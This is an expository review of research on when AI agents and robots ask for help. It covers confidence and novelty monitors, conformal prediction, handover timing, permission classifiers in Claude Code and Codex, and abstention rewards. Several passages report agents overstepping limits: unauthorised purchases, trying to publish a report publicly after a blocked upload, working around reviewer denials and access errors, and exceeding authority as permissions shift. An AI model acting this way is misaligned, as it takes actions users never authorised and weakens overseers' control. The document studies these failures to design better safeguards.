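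### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest kind of monitor asks for help when the policy's confidence falls below a threshold. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker "junior" model hands difficult queries to a stronger "senior" one. After each token (a word or part of one), the system measures the junior model's uncertainty, for example from how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It then updates the estimated chance that the junior model will succeed. If this chance starts at 80% (1.39 in log-odds) and each uncertain token subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds, it falls to 64% after one such token and 45% after two. With a threshold of 50%, the senior model takes over after the second uncertain token and receives a written summary of the work so far.

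A confidence monitor can't detect an error that the policy makes confidently. If the agent has learned mostly from American code, it may give month-first dates a probability of 95% for a customer in London. The signal can also measure the wrong thing. Some robot systems generate several candidate actions by adding perturbations, so the spread among the candidates is already available as a possible signal of uncertainty. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) found that such signals fail because they reflect the perturbation, not the policy's uncertainty.

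A second kind of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained several copies of a robot's policy on different samples of the same demonstrations. When the copies choose very different actions, the situation probably resembles nothing in the demonstrations. But a familiar situation can still be difficult, such as bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth, or ambiguous, such as the request for a date column. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more training data won't help if the input leaves out the information that determines the answer.

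Learned predictors of failure can catch familiar but difficult cases. SAFE, a method for robots that follow written instructions, trains a small network to estimate the risk of failure at each step from the policy's internal activations, without changing the policy. Hoque and colleagues instead trained a model to estimate the robot's chance of reaching its goal from its current position. Like the policy, these predictors cannot learn from unrecorded mistakes. They can also become outdated when the policy changes, so Zhang and Cho retrained their safety policy after each round of training the driving policy.

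Fixed rules depend on the action and need no estimate of whether the agent is right. IMDA, Singapore's government agency for the digital economy, recommends checkpoints where a human must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. Such a rule stops the deletion of a production database even if the agent is certain the customer wants it. It also stops every deletion the customer does want, and it doesn't catch a harmless-looking edit that gets all the dates wrong. Claude Code has a stricter rule for sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. Its classifier is designed never to approve this, so users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

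According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules let most of Claude Code's actions go ahead, and only those that could do real harm reach a classifier, which compares them with what the user authorised. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's own messages, because the agent could use them to justify a bad action. It did worse on real cases of overreach when Anthropic included those messages and the results of tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when Anthropic also removed the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier can't check whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up.

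Combining monitors can cover some of these gaps. Hoque and colleagues' robot calls a human if its situation is unfamiliar or risky. They needed both tests because the learned risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A confidence threshold is hard to choose when the model's confidence is inaccurate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from past cases and guarantees a chosen success rate, however poor the confidence scores are. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. The system keeps the options whose probability meets the threshold. If only one remains, the robot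 acts on it. Otherwise it asks a human to choose.

Suppose the coding agent's builders know the right date format for nine past requests. The policy gave those formats probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15. The builders will accept an error rate ε of 20%.

1. They subtract each probability from 1 to get a score, which is high when the policy thought the right answer unlikely. In order, the scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85.
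2. With N past cases, they count up to position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60.
3. For each new request, the monitor keeps every format with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

If the builders accept an error rate of only 10%, they use the ninth score, 0.85, and the monitor keeps every format with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Probability of day first, month first, year first | ε = 20% | ε = 10% |
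|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | Act | Act |
| 0.80, 0.17, 0.03 | Act | Ask |
| 0.52, 0.45, 0.03 | Ask | Ask |

The guarantee assumes that the new request comes from the same source as the other nine. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the monitor keeps the right format. If the customer always picks the right format when the agent offers it, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time. Nine cases are too few for a 95% guarantee, which needs at least 19. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They also made the threshold strict enough for the guarantee to hold for 99% of possible sets of past cases, since any one set can be unrepresentative by chance.

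When a model's confidence estimates are poor, the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. GPT-3.5, an older language model, was biased toward options labelled D and E regardless of their content. It still met the target in a test without the physical robot, but needed help in 86% of cases.

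Ren and colleagues extended the guarantee to tasks with several steps by scoring each past task on the step where the right option had the lowest probability. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Conformal prediction controls the error rate but doesn't limit how many questions the person has to answer. Unlike the asking rule, it doesn't weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake.

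Later work uses the same method to choose what kind of help to request. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) had a robot generate ten possible movements, predict the outcome of each and describe it in words. A model that handles images and text then judged which descriptions matched the instruction, with "none of the above" as another option. If conformal prediction keeps one movement, the robot carries it out. If it keeps several options, the robot asks a clarifying question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a human to take control and learns from their actions.

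In a cup-sorting task, humans intervened for 6% of the steps in an average attempt with Yuan and colleagues' method and 16% with EnsembleDAgger. EnsembleDAgger calls a human when several copies of the policy disagree. The copies can choose different ways to grasp a cup that would all work, so disagreement alone causes unnecessary calls. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of intervention, which favours their method if questions take a long time to answer.

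### What the guarantee assumes

Ren and colleagues assume that the human answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. The second assumption failed in the kitchen, where the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee is also an average, so a monitor could meet an 80% target while failing on every request from the most difficult fifth of customers.

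The most demanding assumption is that deployment resembles the past cases. Suppose the builders calibrated their monitor on customers in London, and the policy gives day-first dates a probability of 0.9. If the policy still gives them 0.9 when the company starts selling to Chicago, the monitor will keep only that format, and the agent will get nearly every American customer's dates wrong without asking. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of when robots should call for help, notes that the formal guarantee holds in only one of its test conditions, where the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution.

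Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare SAFE's failure predictor for such changes. They ran the robot again with extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions, then used these runs to train and calibrate the predictor. They tested it under conditions that included new objects, different lighting and new tasks, and measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the predictor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct.

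| Physical robot's policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The extra data helped with both policies, but for π₀ even the improved monitor had a lower F1 score than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule scores well because more than half of the attempts failed, but it would be useless because the robot would never get to work. The monitor's scores are also averages over nine thresholds, some of them poor choices. Even so, they suggest that adding likely changes to the calibration data only partly solves the problem.

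SAFE also uses conformal prediction, but for a different purpose from KnowNo. It sets its threshold from successful attempts, which limits how often the monitor interrupts a robot that would have succeeded, but not how many failures the monitor misses. A claim that a monitor has a "conformal guarantee" therefore means little unless the reader knows which error the guarantee limits.

### Human-gated and robot-gated control

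Much of the research on handovers comes from interactive imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying an expert who also corrects it while it works. In human-gated methods, the expert watches the robot and decides when to take over. In robot-gated methods, such as Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger, an automatic monitor calls her.

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) used a human-gated method to teach a car to weave between stationary vehicles. The expert took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Earlier methods switched control back and forth at random, or asked experts to label actions while the car did something else. Kelly and colleagues argue that people demonstrate better when they have uninterrupted control. Their method doesn't suit tasks where a human can't recognise danger and react quickly.

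Kelly and colleagues also used the expert's decisions to calibrate a possible automatic monitor. They trained several copies of the driving network and recorded how much the copies disagreed each time the expert took over. They used the average disagreement over the last quarter of these takeovers as a threshold for telling safe situations from unsafe ones.

Human-gated control requires someone to watch constantly, so it works badly when one person supervises many robots. Hoque and colleagues instead let the supervisor choose how often she is called. If she chooses about 1% of steps, the thresholds for risk and novelty are set at the levels that only the top 1% of past situations exceeded. This reverses the logic of conformal prediction, since it fixes the number of calls and lets the error rate vary. Hoque and colleagues also used a stricter threshold for returning control to the robot than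 for calling the human. With a single threshold, a robot whose risk hovered around it would repeatedly call her and then take back control. In a study with ten people, each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots did 80% better than under the next best method, and the people did 58% better on their own task.

### TimelyDAgger and the timing of a handover

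A monitor that correctly predicts failure may still call the human at the wrong moment. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats whether to call an expert and when to hand over as separate decisions. In its set-up, the expert finishes the task after taking over, and the robot's policy then trains on her actions. She mostly demonstrates what the robot already does well if she takes over too early, but if she waits too long, she spends time undoing its mistakes and may not demonstrate some of what it needs to learn.

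One experiment tested the effect of timing directly with a simulated robot that had to open a drawer and grasp an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. The expert took over at one of six fixed steps, and every version of the policy trained on the same number of expert actions. After training, the robot succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the takeover came at step 80.

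TimelyDAgger's monitor reads the features that pass from the part of the policy that interprets images and instructions to the part that generates movements. It uses principal component analysis to find the main ways these features vary across successful demonstrations. It then measures how much of the current features those components can't account for, and calls the expert when the remainder exceeds a threshold. The monitor is therefore a novelty detector and needs no examples of failure.

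The expert's first few actions then show whether the call was well timed:

- If she reverses the robot's last movement, the call came too late, and the monitor lowers its threshold.
- If she doesn't, and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as she did, the call came too early, and the monitor raises its threshold.
- In all other cases the threshold stays the same.

Each adjustment multiplies the threshold by e^−β or e^β. If β = 0.1, a threshold of 10 drops to 9.05 after a late call and rises to 11.05 after an early one.

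Zhao and colleagues tested TimelyDAgger in 15 combinations of simulated tasks and robot models. They measured how well the monitor detected failures, how much of the expert's demonstration covered the skill the robot lacked, and how often the robot succeeded after training. On each measure, TimelyDAgger had the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations. When the drawer's handle was in an unfamiliar position, for instance, the robot succeeded 68% of the time after training, compared with 55% for the best alternative.

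These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from timing. The strongest rival failure detectors were often nearly as accurate, but Zhao and colleagues didn't include them when they compared success after training. The experiment with fixed takeover steps is better evidence, and so is a test on two tasks in which they turned off the threshold adjustments. Without the adjustments, the robot learned less from the same number of expert actions.

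In the simulations, a program played the expert, and Zhao and colleagues assumed it could always finish the task. They therefore didn't measure the main danger of asking for help late, which is that nobody can repair the damage by then. The simulated version of human-gated control also took over only when a fixed rule detected failure, whereas a real supervisor might have acted sooner. On a physical robot that plugged in a cable, TimelyDAgger did better than human-gated control with the socket in two new positions, but the results come from selected sequences of 30 trials.

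The handover that teaches a robot the most may come too late to protect the task. An expert who takes over immediately prevents every later mistake, but in the drawer experiment the robot trained this way succeeded only 42% of the time. A coding agent that is about to overwrite last year's exports should hand over control first, even if a later handover would make a more useful training example.

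## The case for splitting the decision between agent and monitor

A third design splits the decision. The agent asks about the customer's preferences, such as which date format to use, and a separate monitor decides when an action, such as overwriting last year's exports, needs permission.

### Different incentives for questions and approvals

A reward for finishing tasks gives the agent some reason to ask which date format is right, because the answer makes success more likely, but no such reason to ask before overwriting the exports. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the new export exists, asking subtracts 0.2, the customer would approve the overwrite 60% of the time, and a refusal ends the task. The agent then earns 1 by overwriting without asking and an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 by asking first.

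Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that because Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is trained to complete the user's task, it is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They therefore give the approval decision to a second model.

The two decisions also differ in which errors are acceptable. A company can sensibly accept a few wrong date formats in return for fewer interruptions, and it may want to adjust that trade-off when staff are busy. But it probably wants a rule about deleting production data to hold no matter how busy its staff are or how sure the agent is.

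One objection to splitting the decision is that the builders of each partial safeguard may treat the other as sufficient. Suppose the agent asks before 90% of the actions it has no authority to take, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest. Only 1% get through. If the agent's builders rely on the monitor and let the agent ask before only 50% of these actions, 5% get through. If the monitor's builders also rely on the agent and review only half as many actions, the monitor catches 45% and 27.5% get through. Even the original 1% is correct only if the monitor does as well on the cases the agent misses as on any others, which it won't if the same vague instruction misleads both.

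Claude Code has a mild version of this problem. Its auto mode discourages clarifying questions but doesn't review ordinary file edits, so turning it on can make a wrong date format more likely without adding a check that would catch it.

### A separate module with a fixed number of requests

An early way to split the decision was to put asking in its own module and limit how often it could ask. Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, trained an agent to find objects in photorealistic simulated homes. It received requests such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms" and could ask an advisor for directions. The advisor, a program with access to the map, put the next few moves into words. Each step worked as follows:

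1. The navigation module looked at the camera image and gave each possible move a tentative probability.
2. The asking module read the image, those probabilities, the navigation module's internal state and the number of requests left. It then decided whether to ask.
3. The navigation module chose a move, using the advisor's directions if there were any.

If a journey has 20 steps, each reply covers 4 steps, and the builders want the advisor to guide 40% of the journey, the agent gets 20 × 0.4 / 4 = 2 requests. The asking module only has to choose good moments for them, without weighing the burden of a question against its value.

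Neither module learned from rewards. The asking module imitated a rule-based teacher that knew the map and asked for help when, for example, the agent had strayed from the shortest path, had stayed in one place too long or gave every move a similar probability. Training normally sends a module's errors back through everything that produced its inputs, so mistakes about asking would have changed the navigation module too. Nguyen and colleagues blocked these changes because the agent did worse with them in early experiments.

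In homes new to it, the agent succeeded 6.4% of the time without help and 25.1% when it asked for help at random moments. With the learned asking module, it succeeded 34.5% of the time on the same budget, almost as often as with the teacher (35.0%).

The block protects navigation from mistakes about asking, but the asking module still reads the navigation module's state, so a confident mistake about the route can mislead both. A fixed budget also doesn't account for what is at stake. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the agent uses its last request partway through and has to finish alone. A coding agent in that position could reasonably guess a date format, but it shouldn't overwrite the exports just because it has run out of requests.

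### A detector of irreversible states

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), simulated robots in training asked for help when they were probably stuck in a state they could not reverse, for instance after knocking an object off a table. A classifier estimated the probability that the robot could still recover by itself, and the robot called a human when that probability fell below 50%. The human reset the scene and labelled the states the robot had visited since the last call.

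Labelling took little work. Once a robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so the human only has to find the step where that happened. The human can check the middle of the record, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A record of 100,000 steps needs only about 17 checks. In two tasks that involved moving objects on a table, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one every 25,000 steps, and they asked for help less often as training went on.

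These requests bring in a human only after the object has fallen, which would be too late for a coding agent. A person can easily put a mug back on a table, but perhaps nobody can restore the overwritten exports. A permission monitor therefore has to judge whether the next action would be irreversible.

The detector and the policy are also not fully separate, because the detector's estimates help train the policy. A robot that enters an irreversible state receives a penalty that leaves it worse off than any ordinary reward would. Until a human has labelled a state, the detector's estimate determines how much of that penalty applies. If the detector wrongly rates a state as safe, training does too little to discourage the robot from entering it, and the robot doesn't call for help once it is there. The opposite mistake occurred in a maze, where the detector marked safe areas away from the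 route as irreversible. This helped the robot learn by keeping it on the route, but the same mistake in a deployed monitor would cause needless calls.

### A price for each question

A deployer can also set the price of a question and let the agent decide which questions are worth it. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a language model to work this way. Given an ambiguous question, the model can answer directly, answer several likely meanings at once, or ask for clarification first. Its instructions state two prices, α for each clarifying question and β for each word of the final answer. Its reward is:

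accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The training has four steps, which Berant and colleagues repeated three times:

1. One copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, plays a user who knows the intended meaning. Another copy plays the assistant, which receives only the ambiguous question and the prices.
2. The two hold many conversations about each question at randomly chosen prices. A clarifying question costs 0, 2 or 20, and a word costs 0.1, 0.7 or 5.
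3. For each question and pair of prices, a program finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the possible meanings.
4. For each meaning, the program picks the best conversation that follows this sequence, and the assistant trains on it.

Averaging scores across the possible meanings of a request keeps the assistant from learning to make lucky guesses. Suppose a guess at the date format scores 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, while asking leads to a score of 95. If asking a question deducts 20 points and there is no penalty for length, asking scores 75 and guessing scores 50 on average. But the best single conversation is one where the guess happened to be right, which scores 100, so training on the best conversations alone would teach the assistant to guess.

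Berant and colleagues tested the assistant on general-knowledge questions and on questions about financial documents. The results for ambiguous questions, averaged over all the prices, were:

| Assistant | General knowledge: reward | General knowledge: accuracy | Finance: reward | Finance: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the prices but no training | −34.5 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 55.3 |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 52.3 |
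| Always asks first | −9.6 | 16.3 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Trained with prices | 6.6 | 19.9 | 54.3 | 65.7 |

The trained assistant did best on every measure, but asking at better times was only part of the reason. On general knowledge, training the model only to give better direct answers raised the reward from 1.3 to 3.6.

The assistant also asked less often as the price rose. On general knowledge, it asked in 55% of conversations when questions were free, 43% when they cost 2 and 18% when they cost 20. At prices between those used in training, it asked at intermediate rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that received the prices in its instructions without this training, instead asked more often at the higher price, going from 24% when questions were free to 50% when they cost 20. The newer Gemini 3 Flash went from 34% to 22%, so later models may need less training to adjust to a price.

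Choosing the right questions to drop is harder than asking fewer. Raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed the best decision about whether to ask in some cases. The trained assistant made the correct change in 45% of those cases on general knowledge and 62% on finance.

Still, a policy that takes the price as an input needs no retraining when staff become busy, which removes one advantage of a monitor with an adjustable threshold. A deployer can also adjust the price for the harm a mistake would do. Under the asking rule, if a question costs 20 and a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the deployer should set the price at 20/(1 + 3) = 5. But someone has to know the stakes in advance, and a high price on every request would discourage approval requests too, which is a reason to apply the price only to clarifying questions and enforce permissions separately.

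### Claude Code's layers of permission

In Claude Code, the agent decides when to use its question tool, while several layers of rules determine what it may do. According to Anthropic, fixed rules can block an action or require the user's approval before the classifier evaluates it. Auto mode also suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, since dangerous commands could otherwise skip the classifier.

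The classifier works in two stages. A fast check that leans towards blocking runs first, and a slower check then reconsiders only the actions it blocked. In an early test by Anthropic, the first check stopped 8.5% of actions in ordinary use, and the second reduced the share of harmless actions stopped to 0.4%. The second check also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first check to 17% after both. The classifier later missed a smaller share, 11%, in the study with paid testers, perhaps because the commands in that study were clearly dangerous.

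When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way without working around the block, so the user may not be asked anything. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. If Claude Code can't reach a user, repeated blocks end the process.

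Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kinds of tasks, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap.

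### Confirmation and review in OpenAI's agents

OpenAI trains its agents to ask for approval themselves. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. A separate "Watch Mode" monitored the user. In sensitive places, such as the user's e-mail account, it paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation, even if the agent saw no reason to stop.

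High scores on such tests don't rule out failures in use. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, was also supposed to ask before buying anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, a user asked it to compare grocery prices, and it reportedly made a $31.43 purchase without the user's consent.

Developers can now write their own confirmation policy into the agent's instructions, so they can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest version of the model, scored 98% for confirming financial transactions, 99% for high-stakes messages and 93% for other actions.

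OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a written policy adds to training. OpenAI tested Sol and the newer Astra on workplace tasks designed to provoke mistakes, and measured how often each model caused an unintended outcome.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no written policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no written policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
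| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The written policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but Astra's by only about an eighth. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so training can achieve much of what previously required written instructions.

Codex also has a barrier that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. According to OpenAI, the operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area that typically contains only the current project. The agent has to request approval to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the user can let a second agent answer these requests. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The second agent approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. After those denials, the first agent finds a safer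 way in four cases and asks the user in three.

In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far. It rejected 99.3% of actions in which hostile text had led the agent to run malicious code, leak secrets or upload data. But like Claude Code's classifier, it never reviews routine edits to the project's own files.

Even with a separate monitor, safety depends partly on the agent's training, because a denial protects the user only if the agent accepts it or has no way around it. OpenAI tested how agents respond when the reviewer has just denied a request. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of attempts, usually with a similar command, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and Astra in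 19%.

### When consent is unclear

The split works best if the monitor can judge permission without working out what the user wants, but monitors' mistakes suggest it often can't. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

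OpenAI found a similar weakness when it adapted Auto-review for Dots, its always-on personal agents. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. Dots also had trouble with such cases. In one test, their permissions often changed over a series of tasks without the user saying so. They went moderately beyond their authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

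Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Codex's reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls. This may help the reviewer determine what the user agreed to, but it also exposes the reviewer to the manipulation that Anthropic's design avoids. A clarifying question could provide better evidence. If the agent asks whether "old branches" includes the shared copies on the server, the user's reply would show both what the user wants and what the agent may delete. This works only if the agent notices the ambiguity and the monitor receives the reply.

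If the agent and the monitor tend to fail on the same cases, adding the monitor will help less than their separate scores suggest. According to the developer blog Tenten, in an OpenAI test of agents using computers, Auto-review reduced unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. The same proportional reduction would have left Astra at about 0.5%. The mistakes that remain after better training may also be the ones a monitor is most likely to miss.

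## How rewards for abstention push models towards never or always declining

An agent's training still affects how readily it admits that it doesn't know something when a monitor is added. Researchers have studied this effect most closely for abstention, where a model either answers a question or responds "I don't know", and each outcome has a fixed reward. Even in these simple experiments, training often produces a model that answers everything, and sometimes one that answers almost nothing.

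### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models. Model A abstains when it is uncertain and never gives a false answer. Model B is the same, except that it guesses when uncertain. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, Model B scores higher, because some of its guesses are right and Model A gets 0 whenever it abstains.

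A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proves that whatever the model believes about the answer, at least one response has a higher expected score than abstaining. Abstaining always scores 0, and because some possible response must be right, at least one has a chance above zero. If a test asked which of three date formats a customer wanted, the most likely format would be right at least a third of the time. Asking the customer to clarify would score 0 under this grading, the same as abstaining.

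Scores on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions, show this effect. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who compared only accuracy would reject the safeguard.

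Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests applies equally to training. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, and reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong grade as its outcome reward.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to make a wrong answer worse than no answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses a ternary reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected reward for answering is p(1 + λ) − λ, as in the asking rule, which is positive only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore abstain below 50% confidence if λ is 1, below 75% if λ is 3, and below about 95% if λ is 20.

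A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues show that a credit of λ/(1 + λ) is equivalent to a penalty of λ. At λ = 3, abstaining would earn 0.75 points and a wrong answer would earn 0.

Merely telling a model about the penalty has had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and stated penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with that record would lose about 9 points per question on average, while never answering would have scored 0.

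The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more to the stated rules, abstaining more often as the reward for abstaining rose. But at reward levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may adjust better. Still, both results suggest that training matters more than instructions.

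### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Many experiments with abstention rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same question:

1. The model responds to a question several times, often eight.
2. A grader gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. The result is the response's advantage.
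4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose six of the eight responses are wrong and earn −1, while the other two are abstentions and earn 0. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each abstention has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58.

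Suppose an abstention earns −0.9, which is barely better than a wrong answer. The average is −0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so the advantage of abstaining is 0.075/0.0433, which is again +1.73. The gap between the two rewards and the standard deviation have both shrunk to a tenth of what they were, so their ratio is unchanged. For the same reason, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 20 has no effect in this group. Training pushes the model towards abstaining equally hard, however serious a mistake would be.

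The sizes of the rewards matter only if the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows the advantage of abstaining in groups with two abstentions.

| Other six responses | Right 1, otherwise 0 | +1, 0, −1 | +1, 0, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong | −0.38 | +0.71 | +1.07 |
| 3 right, 3 wrong | −0.77 | 0 | +0.42 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong | −1.29 | −0.71 | −0.19 |
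| 6 right | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, abstaining never has a positive advantage, and its advantage is negative whenever the group contains a right answer. Training therefore makes abstention steadily rarer.

Under the ternary reward with λ = 1, abstaining has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. For any λ, the advantage is positive exactly when less than λ/(1 + λ) of the attempted answers are right. This is the ideal rule, except that it uses the group's results in place of the model's confidence, so the reward favours abstention on the right questions. But the push is strongest in groups with only two kinds of response, where it doesn't reflect how harmful a mistake is.

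A model can also get stuck at either extreme. If it never abstains, training has no abstentions to reinforce. A model that abstains 1% of the time will produce at least one abstention in only about 8% of groups of eight responses. If the model always abstains, every response in a group earns the same reward, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing more.

### TruthRL and the neutral reward

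In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models using GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They used CRAG, a set of factual questions. In one version of the task, the model also received web pages that might contain the answer.

In that version, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, initially got 48.8% of questions right and 43.5% wrong. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised right answers to 60.3% and almost eliminated abstention, but 39.5% of answers were still wrong. With the ternary reward, the model got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 24%. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

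Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, answering is worthwhile only above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence, respectively. The last two columns below compare the results when a wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
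|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it scores highest at λ = 1. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, +0.5 is better. The model's behavior also changed fairly smoothly as this reward changed, so a ternary reward doesn't inevitably produce an extreme policy. Presumably enough groups contained all three kinds of response for the sizes of the rewards to matter.

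The grader can matter as much as the reward. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to grade answers. When they used a fixed rule instead, the trained model got no questions right, got 3.6% wrong and abstained on the other 96.4%. A rule can easily reject a right answer because of how the answer is worded. If that happened here, many groups that contained right answers would have been graded entirely wrong, and each would have pushed the model towards abstaining.

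### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect from the same ternary reward in *KARL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model from Alibaba, on NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. In one configuration, with 64 examples per training update, the model quickly came to abstain on every question and stopped learning.

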